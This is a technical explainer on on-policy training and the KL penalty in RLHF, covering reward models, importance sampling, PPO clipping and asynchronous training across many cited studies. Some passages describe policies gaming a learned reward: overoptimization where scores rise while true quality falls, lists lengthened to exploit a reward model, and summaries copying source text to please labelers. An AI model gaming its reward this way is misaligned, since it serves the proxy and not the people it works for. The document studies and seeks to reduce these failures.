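# On-policy training and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

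## How RLHF works and what "on-policy" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage in turning a model trained to predict internet text into an assistant. RLHF uses techniques from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward.

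Textbook accounts present RLHF as on-policy RL: the model writes answers, receives scores for them, and learns from its own current behaviour. Practice departs from this in several ways. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls on-policy execution the default for these algorithms, but adds that keeping to it exactly slows training a great deal and that perfect synchronization is impossible anyway. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, notes that a person would ideally judge every answer as the model produces it, but this is too expensive, so developers collect human judgements once, in advance. RLHF also includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. This penalty concerns how far the model has moved, not which model wrote the training data, though the two are easy to confuse.

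### The three stages

The standard RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a contractor writes a good answer to that prompt. Training then raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer, given the tokens before it. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting SFT model has learned to imitate the contractors' answers.

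The second stage turns human preferences into a scoring function. A model produces several different lists of career ideas. One might suggest a short course and a talk with a former colleague, while another offers five variations on staying positive. A labeler ranks them. In the InstructGPT project labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The developers then train a reward model, a language model whose final layer they have replaced so that it outputs a single number, to agree with those rankings. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

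$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$. If the concrete list scores 1.5 and the vague one 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference in scores, so the zero point is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group about 70% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which the training labelers agreed with each other.

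The third stage is the RL proper. The policy, written $\pi$, is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. An action can mean either a single token or the whole response, and both conventions are in use. The two fit together because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

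The reward is the reward model's score for the finished response. Ouyang and colleagues describe the setting as a bandit, which in RL means a problem with one decision and one reward. A customer's prompt arrives, the model answers, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The score doesn't show which of the five career ideas earned it.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts a penalty from each score for drifting from the SFT model. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score, and the advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. PPO then takes a few gradient steps that make responses with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. A clipping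 rule limits how much each batch can change the policy. The updated policy then writes a new batch of responses. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. That figure reflects the combined effect of SFT and RL, but labelers also preferred the PPO models to the SFT models, so RL improved the outputs beyond what SFT had achieved. Developers still use the same loop of sampling, scoring and updating, but their pipelines are now much longer, with many rounds of training and, for mathematics and code, automatic checks in place of the reward model.

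### On-policy and online are different properties

Learning is on-policy when the samples come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from any other distribution, including an older version of the same model. For example, training is on-policy if the policy generates 500 career lists, which are used for a single update and then discarded. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes an off-policy system, where generation and training run at the same time on separate groups of processors, so the policy learns from responses generated by an earlier version of itself.

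Online learning, such as PPO, gathers new samples during training, while offline learning uses a fixed dataset. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to PPO, is offline in its basic form. It trains the model directly on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

A method can be online without being on-policy, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes RLHF with simultaneous generation and training as "online-but-off-policy" because new answers keep arriving, but from a slightly outdated model. Offline methods are almost never on-policy. If a developer samples a dataset from the SFT model and then runs DPO on it, the data match the policy only at the first update.

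"On-policy" is also used more loosely. Lambert notes that in RL research the term means data from the exact current version of the model, whereas in the preference-tuning literature it has come to include data from roughly the same version, such as the checkpoint before preference training began. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, used "on-policy" preference data in this looser sense, mixing answers from the model being trained with answers from other models. The mathematics of policy gradients needs the strict sense, which *AsyncFlow* (2025) says requires the generating model and the learning model to have identical parameters.

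### Why the policy gradient assumes current samples

The aim of RL is to raise the expected reward. For one prompt, with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters and $R$ for the reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every possible response, far too many to enumerate. The way around this is an identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which turns the gradient of the sum into an average:

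$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Now the training code can sample some responses, compute the bracket for each and take the mean. It doesn't need to multiply by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ because sampling already weights each response by its probability, so a response with probability 10% makes up about 10% of the batch. This works only if $\pi_\theta$ itself produced the batch, because another model would produce responses in the wrong proportions.

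Samples from an older version of the policy can bias the update. Suppose the policy can answer the career prompt only as a numbered list (probability 0.9) or as a paragraph (0.1), and its single parameter is the log-odds of the list. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.1 for the list and −0.9 for the paragraph. If both answers earn a reward of 1, the average update should be zero. With samples from the current policy, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0. But if the batch came from an older version that wrote lists and paragraphs equally often, the average is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.4. This pushes the policy away from lists and back towards its old proportions, although neither format is better.

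One repair is importance sampling, which multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. Here the ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for lists and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for paragraphs, and applying them brings the average back to zero. This adds noise because a few samples with large ratios can dominate a batch. Subtracting the average reward, as most implementations do in some form, also fixes this example, but not the general case. Lambert gives a derivation along these lines, in which a correction can cancel the spurious drift while the remaining learning signal still reflects the sampling model's proportions, not the current policy's.

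### KL divergence

Talk of a policy being "close" to another model needs a measure, and RLHF uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is the average of $\log(P(x)/Q(x))$ over samples $x$ from $P$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It equals zero only when the distributions are identical. Researchers often call it a distance, but this is loose usage because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes its value.

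Keep the policy that writes lists 90% of the time, and let the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen model from which one measures, write each format half the time. The reverse KL, which averages over the policy's samples, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.9 \ln \tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats},$$

and the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's samples, is

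$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

The gap grows at the extremes. As the policy's use of paragraphs falls to zero, the reverse KL levels off at 0.69 nats while the forward KL goes to infinity. If the reference model instead writes paragraphs only 1% of the time and the policy writes them half the time, the reverse KL is 1.61 nats and the forward KL is 0.64. The reverse KL therefore penalizes the policy more for taking up things the reference model hardly ever wrote than for dropping things it used to write. RLHF normally uses the reverse KL, partly for a practical reason. The rollouts (the responses sampled for training) already come from the policy, or nearly so, and the training code needs only the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

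### The benefits credited to on-policy RL

Researchers usually claim that on-policy training has three advantages over imitating a fixed dataset.

On-policy training corrects the model on its own mistakes. A model trained only on good demonstrations has no examples of what follows a bad sentence, so an early mistake leads it into unfamiliar text, where more mistakes are likely. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the same problem in training a student model from a stronger teacher. The student learns in contexts that the teacher tends to reach rather than those it will reach itself, and the problem is worst on long outputs. Sun quantifies the argument with results by Ross and colleagues. If a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the demonstrator's states, the bound on its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps grows as $T^2\epsilon$,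 but only as $T\epsilon$ if it trains on the states it visits itself. For a response of 300 tokens and $\epsilon = 0.001$, these expressions equal 90 and 0.3.

Sun concludes that this is why RLHF beats SFT, but the better bound assumes an expert who supplies the right action in every state the learner reaches. RLHF has only a learned score for the response as a whole. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect an advantage from training on a model's own outputs, but it does not establish one for RLHF.

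The second claimed benefit is discovery. Sun observes that offline learning rules out exploration, which makes it hard (though not impossible) to do better than the demonstrations. A policy that samples its own answers may produce a career suggestion that no contractor thought of. If the reward model scores it highly, training makes that suggestion more likely in the future. This only works if the policy produces such answers at least occasionally and the reward model gives good ones high scores.

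Third, on-policy RL seems to disturb a model's other abilities less than further SFT does. Lambert summarizes experiments in which models trained with RL improved at least as much on a new task as those trained with SFT, and lost substantially less of their earlier abilities. He also mentions that Tülu 3 kept its abilities across a broad set of tests, even though its RL stage used only mathematics prompts. The cause is less clear, but candidates include on-policy sampling and, in recipes that use one, an explicit KL penalty.

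### Three distributions and an anchor

Real training runs have at least three distributions in the roles that the simple picture of on-policy training gives to one model: writing the answers, receiving the judgements and learning from them.

The answers that people compare to produce the human labels may not come from the policy being trained. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) models their source as a weighted mixture of several policies, in line with common practice, and allows the labeling prompts to differ from the RL prompts as well. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, learned partly from prompts that labelers had written, while its RL stage used only customers' prompts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers the simplest case, where all the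 labeled answers come from the SFT model, and points out that even then the source typically matches the policy only at the first training step.

Another of the three distributions is the policy that generates the rollouts, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls the behavior policy. The third is the learner, the model being updated. The paper calls the gap between these two "policy drift". The rollouts usually lag the learner by a few updates, while the labels can lag it by the whole run.

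In the standard recipe, the SFT model stays fixed and serves as the reference model for the KL penalty. It generates no rollouts after the start of training, so the policy's distance from it is independent of whether the data are on-policy. A policy trained without a KL penalty may end up very far from the SFT model even if it is fully on-policy, sampling a fresh batch before every update. Learning from rollouts that are four updates old is off-policy, but under a heavy penalty the policy may hardly have moved.

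## The reward model learns from older models' outputs

Even if a PPO run samples a new batch of answers before every update, its reward model was trained on an earlier model's answers, usually the SFT model's. As the policy moves away from that model, it produces kinds of answers that no labeler compared, so the reward model must extrapolate to score them.

For the career prompt, suppose the SFT model always lists either three or five ideas, and labelers prefer five to three 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. A simple reward model that can only give a fixed number of points per idea will learn to give 0.5 points for each, which fits the labels perfectly. RL then lengthens the lists, because each extra idea adds half a point, until the policy writes thirteen ideas. The reward model scores that list 4 points above a list of five, which means it predicts that 98%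 of people would prefer the longer list. But suppose the true quality of a list of $n$ ideas is $n - n^2/16$, which peaks at eight. The list of thirteen is then 1 point worse than the list of five, and only 27% of people would prefer it. More labels comparing lists of three and five would not reveal the mistake, because the true quality and the reward model give the same score difference between them.

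Real policies drift in length. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites an experiment in which the average output grew from 278 to 637 after PPO (the paper gives the first figure in characters and the second in tokens, presumably by mistake). *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports that a reward model lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and lost more on unfamiliar responses. This is a problem for RLHF because the developer can hold the prompts fixed, but training changes the responses by design. The KL penalty limits this loss of accuracy by keeping the policy near the answers that labelers saw.

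### Fresh samples, stored judgements

Because human judgements are costly, Sun describes RLHF as online by nature and offline in practice. Training on stored data would normally bring back the problem of early mistakes leading to further ones. Sun argues that RLHF can avoid much of this because developers know the dynamics of text generation, meaning the rule that gives the next state after each action. A log of a robot arm's movements doesn't show what would have happened if the arm had moved left instead of right. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the token. A developer can therefore generate any number of new answers from the current policy and score them with the reward model. Sun calls this online inverse RL, which means inferring a reward function from recorded data and then optimizing it with new samples.

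He is right about the samples, but knowing the dynamics doesn't help with the judgements. It lets the policy produce a list of thirteen ideas but doesn't show whether anyone would want to read it.

Some theoretical work classifies RLHF as offline or online by how the preference judgements are collected. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines offline RLHF as learning from preferences collected in advance, and online RLHF as collecting more adaptively. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reserves "online" for a loop in which the current policy writes new answers for labeling and both the reward model and the policy then learn from the result. These definitions can cause confusion because they make InstructGPT's method offline RLHF, even though it uses PPO, an online algorithm.

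### An experiment with old and new labels

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared the two arrangements directly. Their policy, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, had four tasks: continuing book passages in a positive tone, continuing them with vivid description, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and summarizing news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

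In the offline version, all the labels were for outputs of the starting model, and the reward model stayed fixed during RL. In the online version, labelers kept judging outputs of the current policy while it trained. The team trained the reward model once before RL and then retrained it 19 times, starting each time from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. Halfway through the two million training episodes, the team had three quarters of the additional labels. For the final comparison, three labelers judged each of 1,024 texts.

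| Task | Labels in each version | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| TL;DR summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR, but its table of results gives 64%. Either way, new labels helped with summaries and made almost no difference to style.

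Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed very little data. Earlier research had shown that a pretrained language model can learn to recognize sentiment from a handful of examples, and their results were about the same with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 labels. Judgements of style probably also extrapolate well, because the continuations were only about 24 tokens long and the words that make one sentence cheerful tend to make another cheerful too.

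Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries by the starting model on each dataset and found only 6 of the 30 accurate on each. If the samples sent to labelers were similar, about 40% of the sets of four contained no accurate summary, so the offline reward model learned largely from choices between inaccurate ones. That fits with their finding that the offline TL;DR policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

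The evidence is noisy, though. Labelers preferred the online TL;DR policy trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%, although more labels should not make a policy worse. That gap is nearly as large as the advantage of online labeling. The researchers also warn that results varied considerably between training runs and that repeating runs with human labelers was expensive.

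New labels also trained the reward model to match the labelers' bad habits. The online policies with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail, and labelers preferred these policies' summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy, and say that online collection made this harder to catch because a poor labeler's answers could enter the training data before anyone noticed. The online system was also hard to build and debug, because a fault in labeling, reward modeling or RL stopped all three. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting labels, training the reward model, freezing it, running RL, and then collecting labels on the new policy's outputs.

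### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to do without new labels altogether. They begin with an argument that the standard recipe is inconsistent, in the statistical sense that its estimates can converge to the wrong values even with unlimited data. Let $\pi_1$ be the SFT model, $\pi_i$ the current policy, and $L_\pi(\theta)$ the expected loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs of answers from $\pi$. With enough data, ordinary training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimize $L_{\pi_1}$. But the reward model now has to score answers from $\pi_i$, for which the best parameters are the $\theta^*$ that minimize $L_{\pi_i}$. By definition,

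$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*),$$

and in general the two sides are equal only while $\pi_i = \pi_1$, which typically means at the first update. The policy gradient depends on the reward model's scores, so from the second update onwards it is generally inconsistent as well. This happens even if the rollouts are perfectly on-policy.

The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences everywhere. If one setting did, it would be optimal for both distributions. The reward model that awards fixed points per idea is misspecified because the right value is +0.5 for choosing between three and five ideas and −0.5 for choosing between eleven and thirteen. Actual reward models are far more flexible, so they should come closer to having a single setting that works for both distributions. The proof shows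 that some error can remain no matter how many labels there are, but it doesn't show how large that error is. In practice labels are limited, which alone can make a reward model extrapolate badly.

The proposed remedy is importance sampling, applied here to the reward model's training data. Each labeled pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

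The weights make pairs of answers count for more if the current policy would be likely to write them. The labeler's choice doesn't appear in the formula for the weights because that choice depends only on the two answers, not on which model wrote them. The developer can compute the weights from the probabilities that the current policy and the older model assign to the answers, without new labels or samples.

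The weights can become very large, and Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Suppose the SFT model writes long lists once in a thousand answers, and the current policy writes them half the time. A pair of long lists then has a weight of 500 × 500 = 250,000. But such a pair turns up only once in a million pairs, and Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 for training, so their data would probably contain no such pair to reweight.

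They therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 250,000 into about 1.01. They also retrain the reward model only after every 100,000 training samples. At that point they move the KL penalty's reference from the SFT model to the current policy, because the new reward model should be accurate there.

The measured gains are large on TL;DR and smaller on chatbot instructions. In the main experiments, a reward model with eight billion parameters, rather than human labelers, labeled the training pairs and judged the results against reference answers. On TL;DR, a model with one billion parameters won 62.9% of comparisons after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the corrected method, averaged over three runs. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO, improved from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. On chatbot instructions,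 two models each gained about three points. When GPT-4.1 nano did the labeling and judging instead, the win rate on TL;DR rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra reward-model training lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

It is much less clear that the reweighting caused these gains. In a test of the method's components, again with a single run of each, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. So most of the two-round improvement came from letting the policy move further from the SFT model, which is unsurprising when the weights are so close to one. Lowering the KL coefficient also helped PPO, though less than the full method. The theoretical problem is real, but these experiments give only weak evidence that reweighting solves it.

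### Collecting labels again

The more direct solution is to have people judge the new policy's answers. Meta did this for its Llama 2 chat models, much as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model. Meta collected these labels in weekly batches and trained five successive versions with RLHF. Before each new round of tuning, it collected preferences on the latest version's outputs, because a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

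This came to 1,418,091 comparisons. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter post published days after the release, put the cost at about $8 million, correcting an earlier estimate of $20 million. That is roughly $5.60 per comparison. The labels still lagged by a round, since judgements of one version's outputs trained the reward model for the next. Meta kept older comparisons in the mix, along with public datasets of other models' answers, and saw no harm from the public data. Old labels may still be good evidence about old kinds of answer and only fail to cover the new kinds.

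Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, reached a similar conclusion in a controlled experiment. They ran four rounds of labeling and RL on a policy with 410 million parameters, using a larger reward model in place of human labelers. Overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. Training each reward model on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest batch. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was also safer, because policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Both choices take more computing time, because the reward model trains on more data each round and the developer discards the previous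 round's RL.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to make the rounds much shorter. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* compares several schedules on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. In the periodic version, they trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or about eight complete training runs for 200,000 comparisons. Shortening the period improves the results but requires more runs. Their online version instead makes a small adjustment to the existing reward model and policy after every batch. When it also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose the most informative pairs for labeling, it needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match an offline method that used 200,000.

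Up-to-date labels can explain only part of that tenfold saving, because the algorithm also chose better questions. Up-to-date labels were also not enough to make training stable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and they prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every learning signal. They simulated the labeler with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could answer immediately. Human labelers would have to keep pace with the training run, and this difficulty led Ziegler and colleagues to prefer collecting labels in batches.

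### AI labelers

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares answers in place of a person, for example by applying a list of written principles. Each judgement takes some computation instead of several dollars of human labeling, so a developer can label answers from the current policy throughout training. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues that found RLAIF's results comparable to those of RLHF. The 2026 paper's own method calculates a reward for each new answer directly from token probabilities, without judgements.

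Lang and colleagues used a substitute that needs no separate judge. They sampled ten answers per prompt from the trained policy and grouped them by meaning. When one group was large enough, they treated an answer from it as preferred to an answer from outside it. They added these artificial pairs to the human ones and retrained both the reward model and the policy. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to a fixed reference model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for PPO. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method and got mixed results, including 57.1% on TL;DR against PPO's 62.9%. The method treats the policy's most common answer as its best, so it can't reward a better but unusual answer.

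Using an AI labeler moves the extrapolation problem from the reward model to the labeler. The labels may be minutes old, but the labeler learned from earlier text, and the policy being trained can still produce answers unlike anything in that text. If the labeler prefers lists of thirteen ideas for the wrong reasons, collecting new labels after every update will only repeat the error.

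## Training samples come from slightly different versions of the model

The answers a policy learns from are seldom exactly on-policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes practical RL with verifiable rewards (automatic checks, such as whether a final answer is correct) as inherently off-policy. It gives three causes: developers reuse each batch for several updates, they generate new answers while training on old ones, and they use different software for generation and training. All three can also occur in RLHF. GRPO is a variant of PPO that has no value function and instead compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

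### From generation to gradient step

Generation software such as vLLM samples an answer to the career prompt token by token and records the probability of each token. The reward model scores the finished answer. Training software such as Megatron then computes the token probabilities again and calculates the gradient. Developers accept this duplication because training software generates text slowly. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that vLLM generated short texts 12 times as fast as a popular training library, using a model with seven billion parameters.

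A developer might generate a batch of 2,048 answers and take a gradient step on 512 at a time. Each step changes the policy, so only the first step is on-policy. By the fourth, the answers come from a version of the model three updates older than the current one. PPO may then go through the whole batch again.

A system that alternates between generating and training also leaves processors idle until the longest answer in the batch is finished. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that this can take more than 100 minutes on some software-engineering tasks, even for a small batch. Asynchronous systems avoid this wait by doing both jobs at once, but the answers they train on are usually at least one update old. In PipelineRL, a design tested in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the learner sends new parameters to the generators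 after every update, even in the middle of an answer. One version of the policy may then write the first three career ideas and the next version the other two.

*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) presents a system that generates samples and trains at the same time but stays strictly on-policy. This requires the parameters to stay fixed until the learner has processed the whole batch.

Even with identical parameters, the two programs give slightly different probabilities. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) attributes this to differences in numerical precision, low-level arithmetic routines, and the order of additions. Order matters because computers round after each operation. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models run at much lower precision and do billions of operations per token. *Diagnosing Training Inference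 Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the resulting differences token by token through an answer by Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out two consequences. The first is that the gradient is biased, as it is with samples from an older version of the policy. The second is a deployment gap, which means that the parameters that work best in the training software may not work best in the generation software that serves users. Reweighting the samples can correct the gradient, but it does not close the deployment gap.

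### Importance ratios and PPO's clip

The importance ratio measures how far the learner has moved from the model that wrote a token. With $\mu$ for that sampling model,

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the generation software gives the token "course" a probability of 0.50. The training software gives it 0.51 with the same parameters and 0.60 after some updates. The full ratio is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits this into an update ratio, 0.60/0.51 ≈ 1.18, which comes from learning, and a mismatch ratio, 0.51/0.50 = 1.02, which comes from the difference in software. PPO implementations often use only the update ratio and so ignore the mismatch.

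PPO maximizes the following quantity, summed over tokens:

$$\min\big(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

Here $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest endpoint. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

Leaving aside the software mismatch, suppose "course" has a sampling probability of 0.50 and an advantage of +1. If its current probability is 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 and the gradient pushes the probability up. At 0.65 the ratio is 1.3, and the expression equals min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2, a constant with zero gradient, so the token no longer affects the update. The same is true at any probability above 0.60. With an advantage of −1, the gradient is instead zero below 0.40. But if the probability has risen to 0.65 when the advantage is −1, the expression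 is min(−1.3, −1.2) = −1.3, which still has a gradient that pushes the probability back down.

Clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy can move. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the learner and the sampling model start out identical, every ratio is 1, so nothing is clipped on the first step. If that step is large, it can take the policy far outside the clipping range, and clipping can't bring it back.

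The clip also does not keep the policy near the SFT model, because the band moves with each new batch. A token's probability could rise by a fifth in each of ten batches, from 5% to 31%, without leaving the band.

### Small errors add up over long answers

A token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token given the text before it. It does not correct for the text itself being more or less likely under the current policy. The exact correction for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so the logarithms add:

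$$\log w = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log r_t.$$

Suppose each token's log-ratio has an independent random error with standard deviation 0.01, so each probability is off by about 1%. The variances of independent errors add up, so over 10,000 tokens the total variance is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, and the standard deviation is also 1. If an answer's total error is one standard deviation from the mean, its weight is off by a factor of 2.7. For a 300-token list of career ideas, the standard deviation is only 0.17 and the factor is 1.19. Real errors are not fully independent, and an error of 0.01 in the same direction on every token would add up to 100 over 10,000 tokens.

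Variable weights waste data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the waste with the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Four answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to 1.6. If the log-weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the effective sample size of a large batch is about 37% of its nominal size, and with standard deviation 2 it is less than 2%. Developers therefore have to choose between token ratios, which leave some bias, and whole-answer weights, which are correct on average but noisy. Most cap the weights in some way, which reduces the noise but adds bias.

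Theory guarantees little for long answers. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the true improvement from an update falls short of the estimated one by at most $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward, $T$ the number of tokens and $D$ the largest shift in the next-token probabilities. With $\xi = 1$ and $D = 0.001$, this limit is 0.18 for 300 tokens and about 200 for 10,000. Rewards between −1 and 1 can change by no more than 2, so the limit guarantees nothing for the longer answer. How much mismatch training can tolerate therefore has to be found by experiment.

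### What delay costs in RLHF

Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how much learning from older answers hurts performance on TL;DR summaries. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters labeled the training pairs and judged the results in place of human labelers. The policy generated $N$ mini-batches of 512 answers before learning from them, with one update per mini-batch. Training is on-policy at $N=1$, while at $N=64$ the last answers are 63 updates old when the policy learns from them. Each run had 256 updates, or about 130,000 answers.

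PPO's win rate against human-written summaries was highest at $N=1$, almost as high at $N=2$, and fell steadily as $N$ increased further. However, when the team plotted win rate against distance from the SFT model, all the runs lay on about the same curve. Older samples slowed the policy's progress along the curve, but the policy didn't have to move farther from the SFT model to reach a given win rate.

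The effect of old samples also depended on the algorithm. In online DPO, the policy generates two answers, the reward model ranks them, and the DPO loss raises the probability of the higher-ranked answer relative to the other. PPO performed better with fresh samples, but online DPO was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N=64$. Old samples also harmed larger policies less, but using a larger reward model made no difference.

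The team then built a system that generates answers while the model trains, so the model learns from answers that are one update old. With online DPO, this system matched synchronous training at each of three model sizes. The team also trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B both ways. GPT-4o preferred its answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time in both cases, but the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On grade-school mathematics, a smaller model scored 52.6% with asynchronous training and 52.2% with synchronous training. Asynchronous training cut the time from 218 to 129 minutes, a saving of 41%, which the paper reports as a 68% increase in speed. Tülu 3 later used the same one-step method.

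Taking two or three updates on each mini-batch gave the two smaller models a higher win rate from the same number of answers, but it made models of all sizes drift further from the SFT model at any given win rate. Reusing answers can still be worthwhile when generation is the bottleneck.

### Much older samples in mathematics and code

Most later research uses verifiable rewards and tests much longer delays. Zheng and colleagues stored answers for 256 updates before training on them, using six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ordinary GRPO's average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 2.6 to 10.6 points lower with these answers than with fresh ones. Even the fresh answers were up to three updates old, because each batch was used for four updates.

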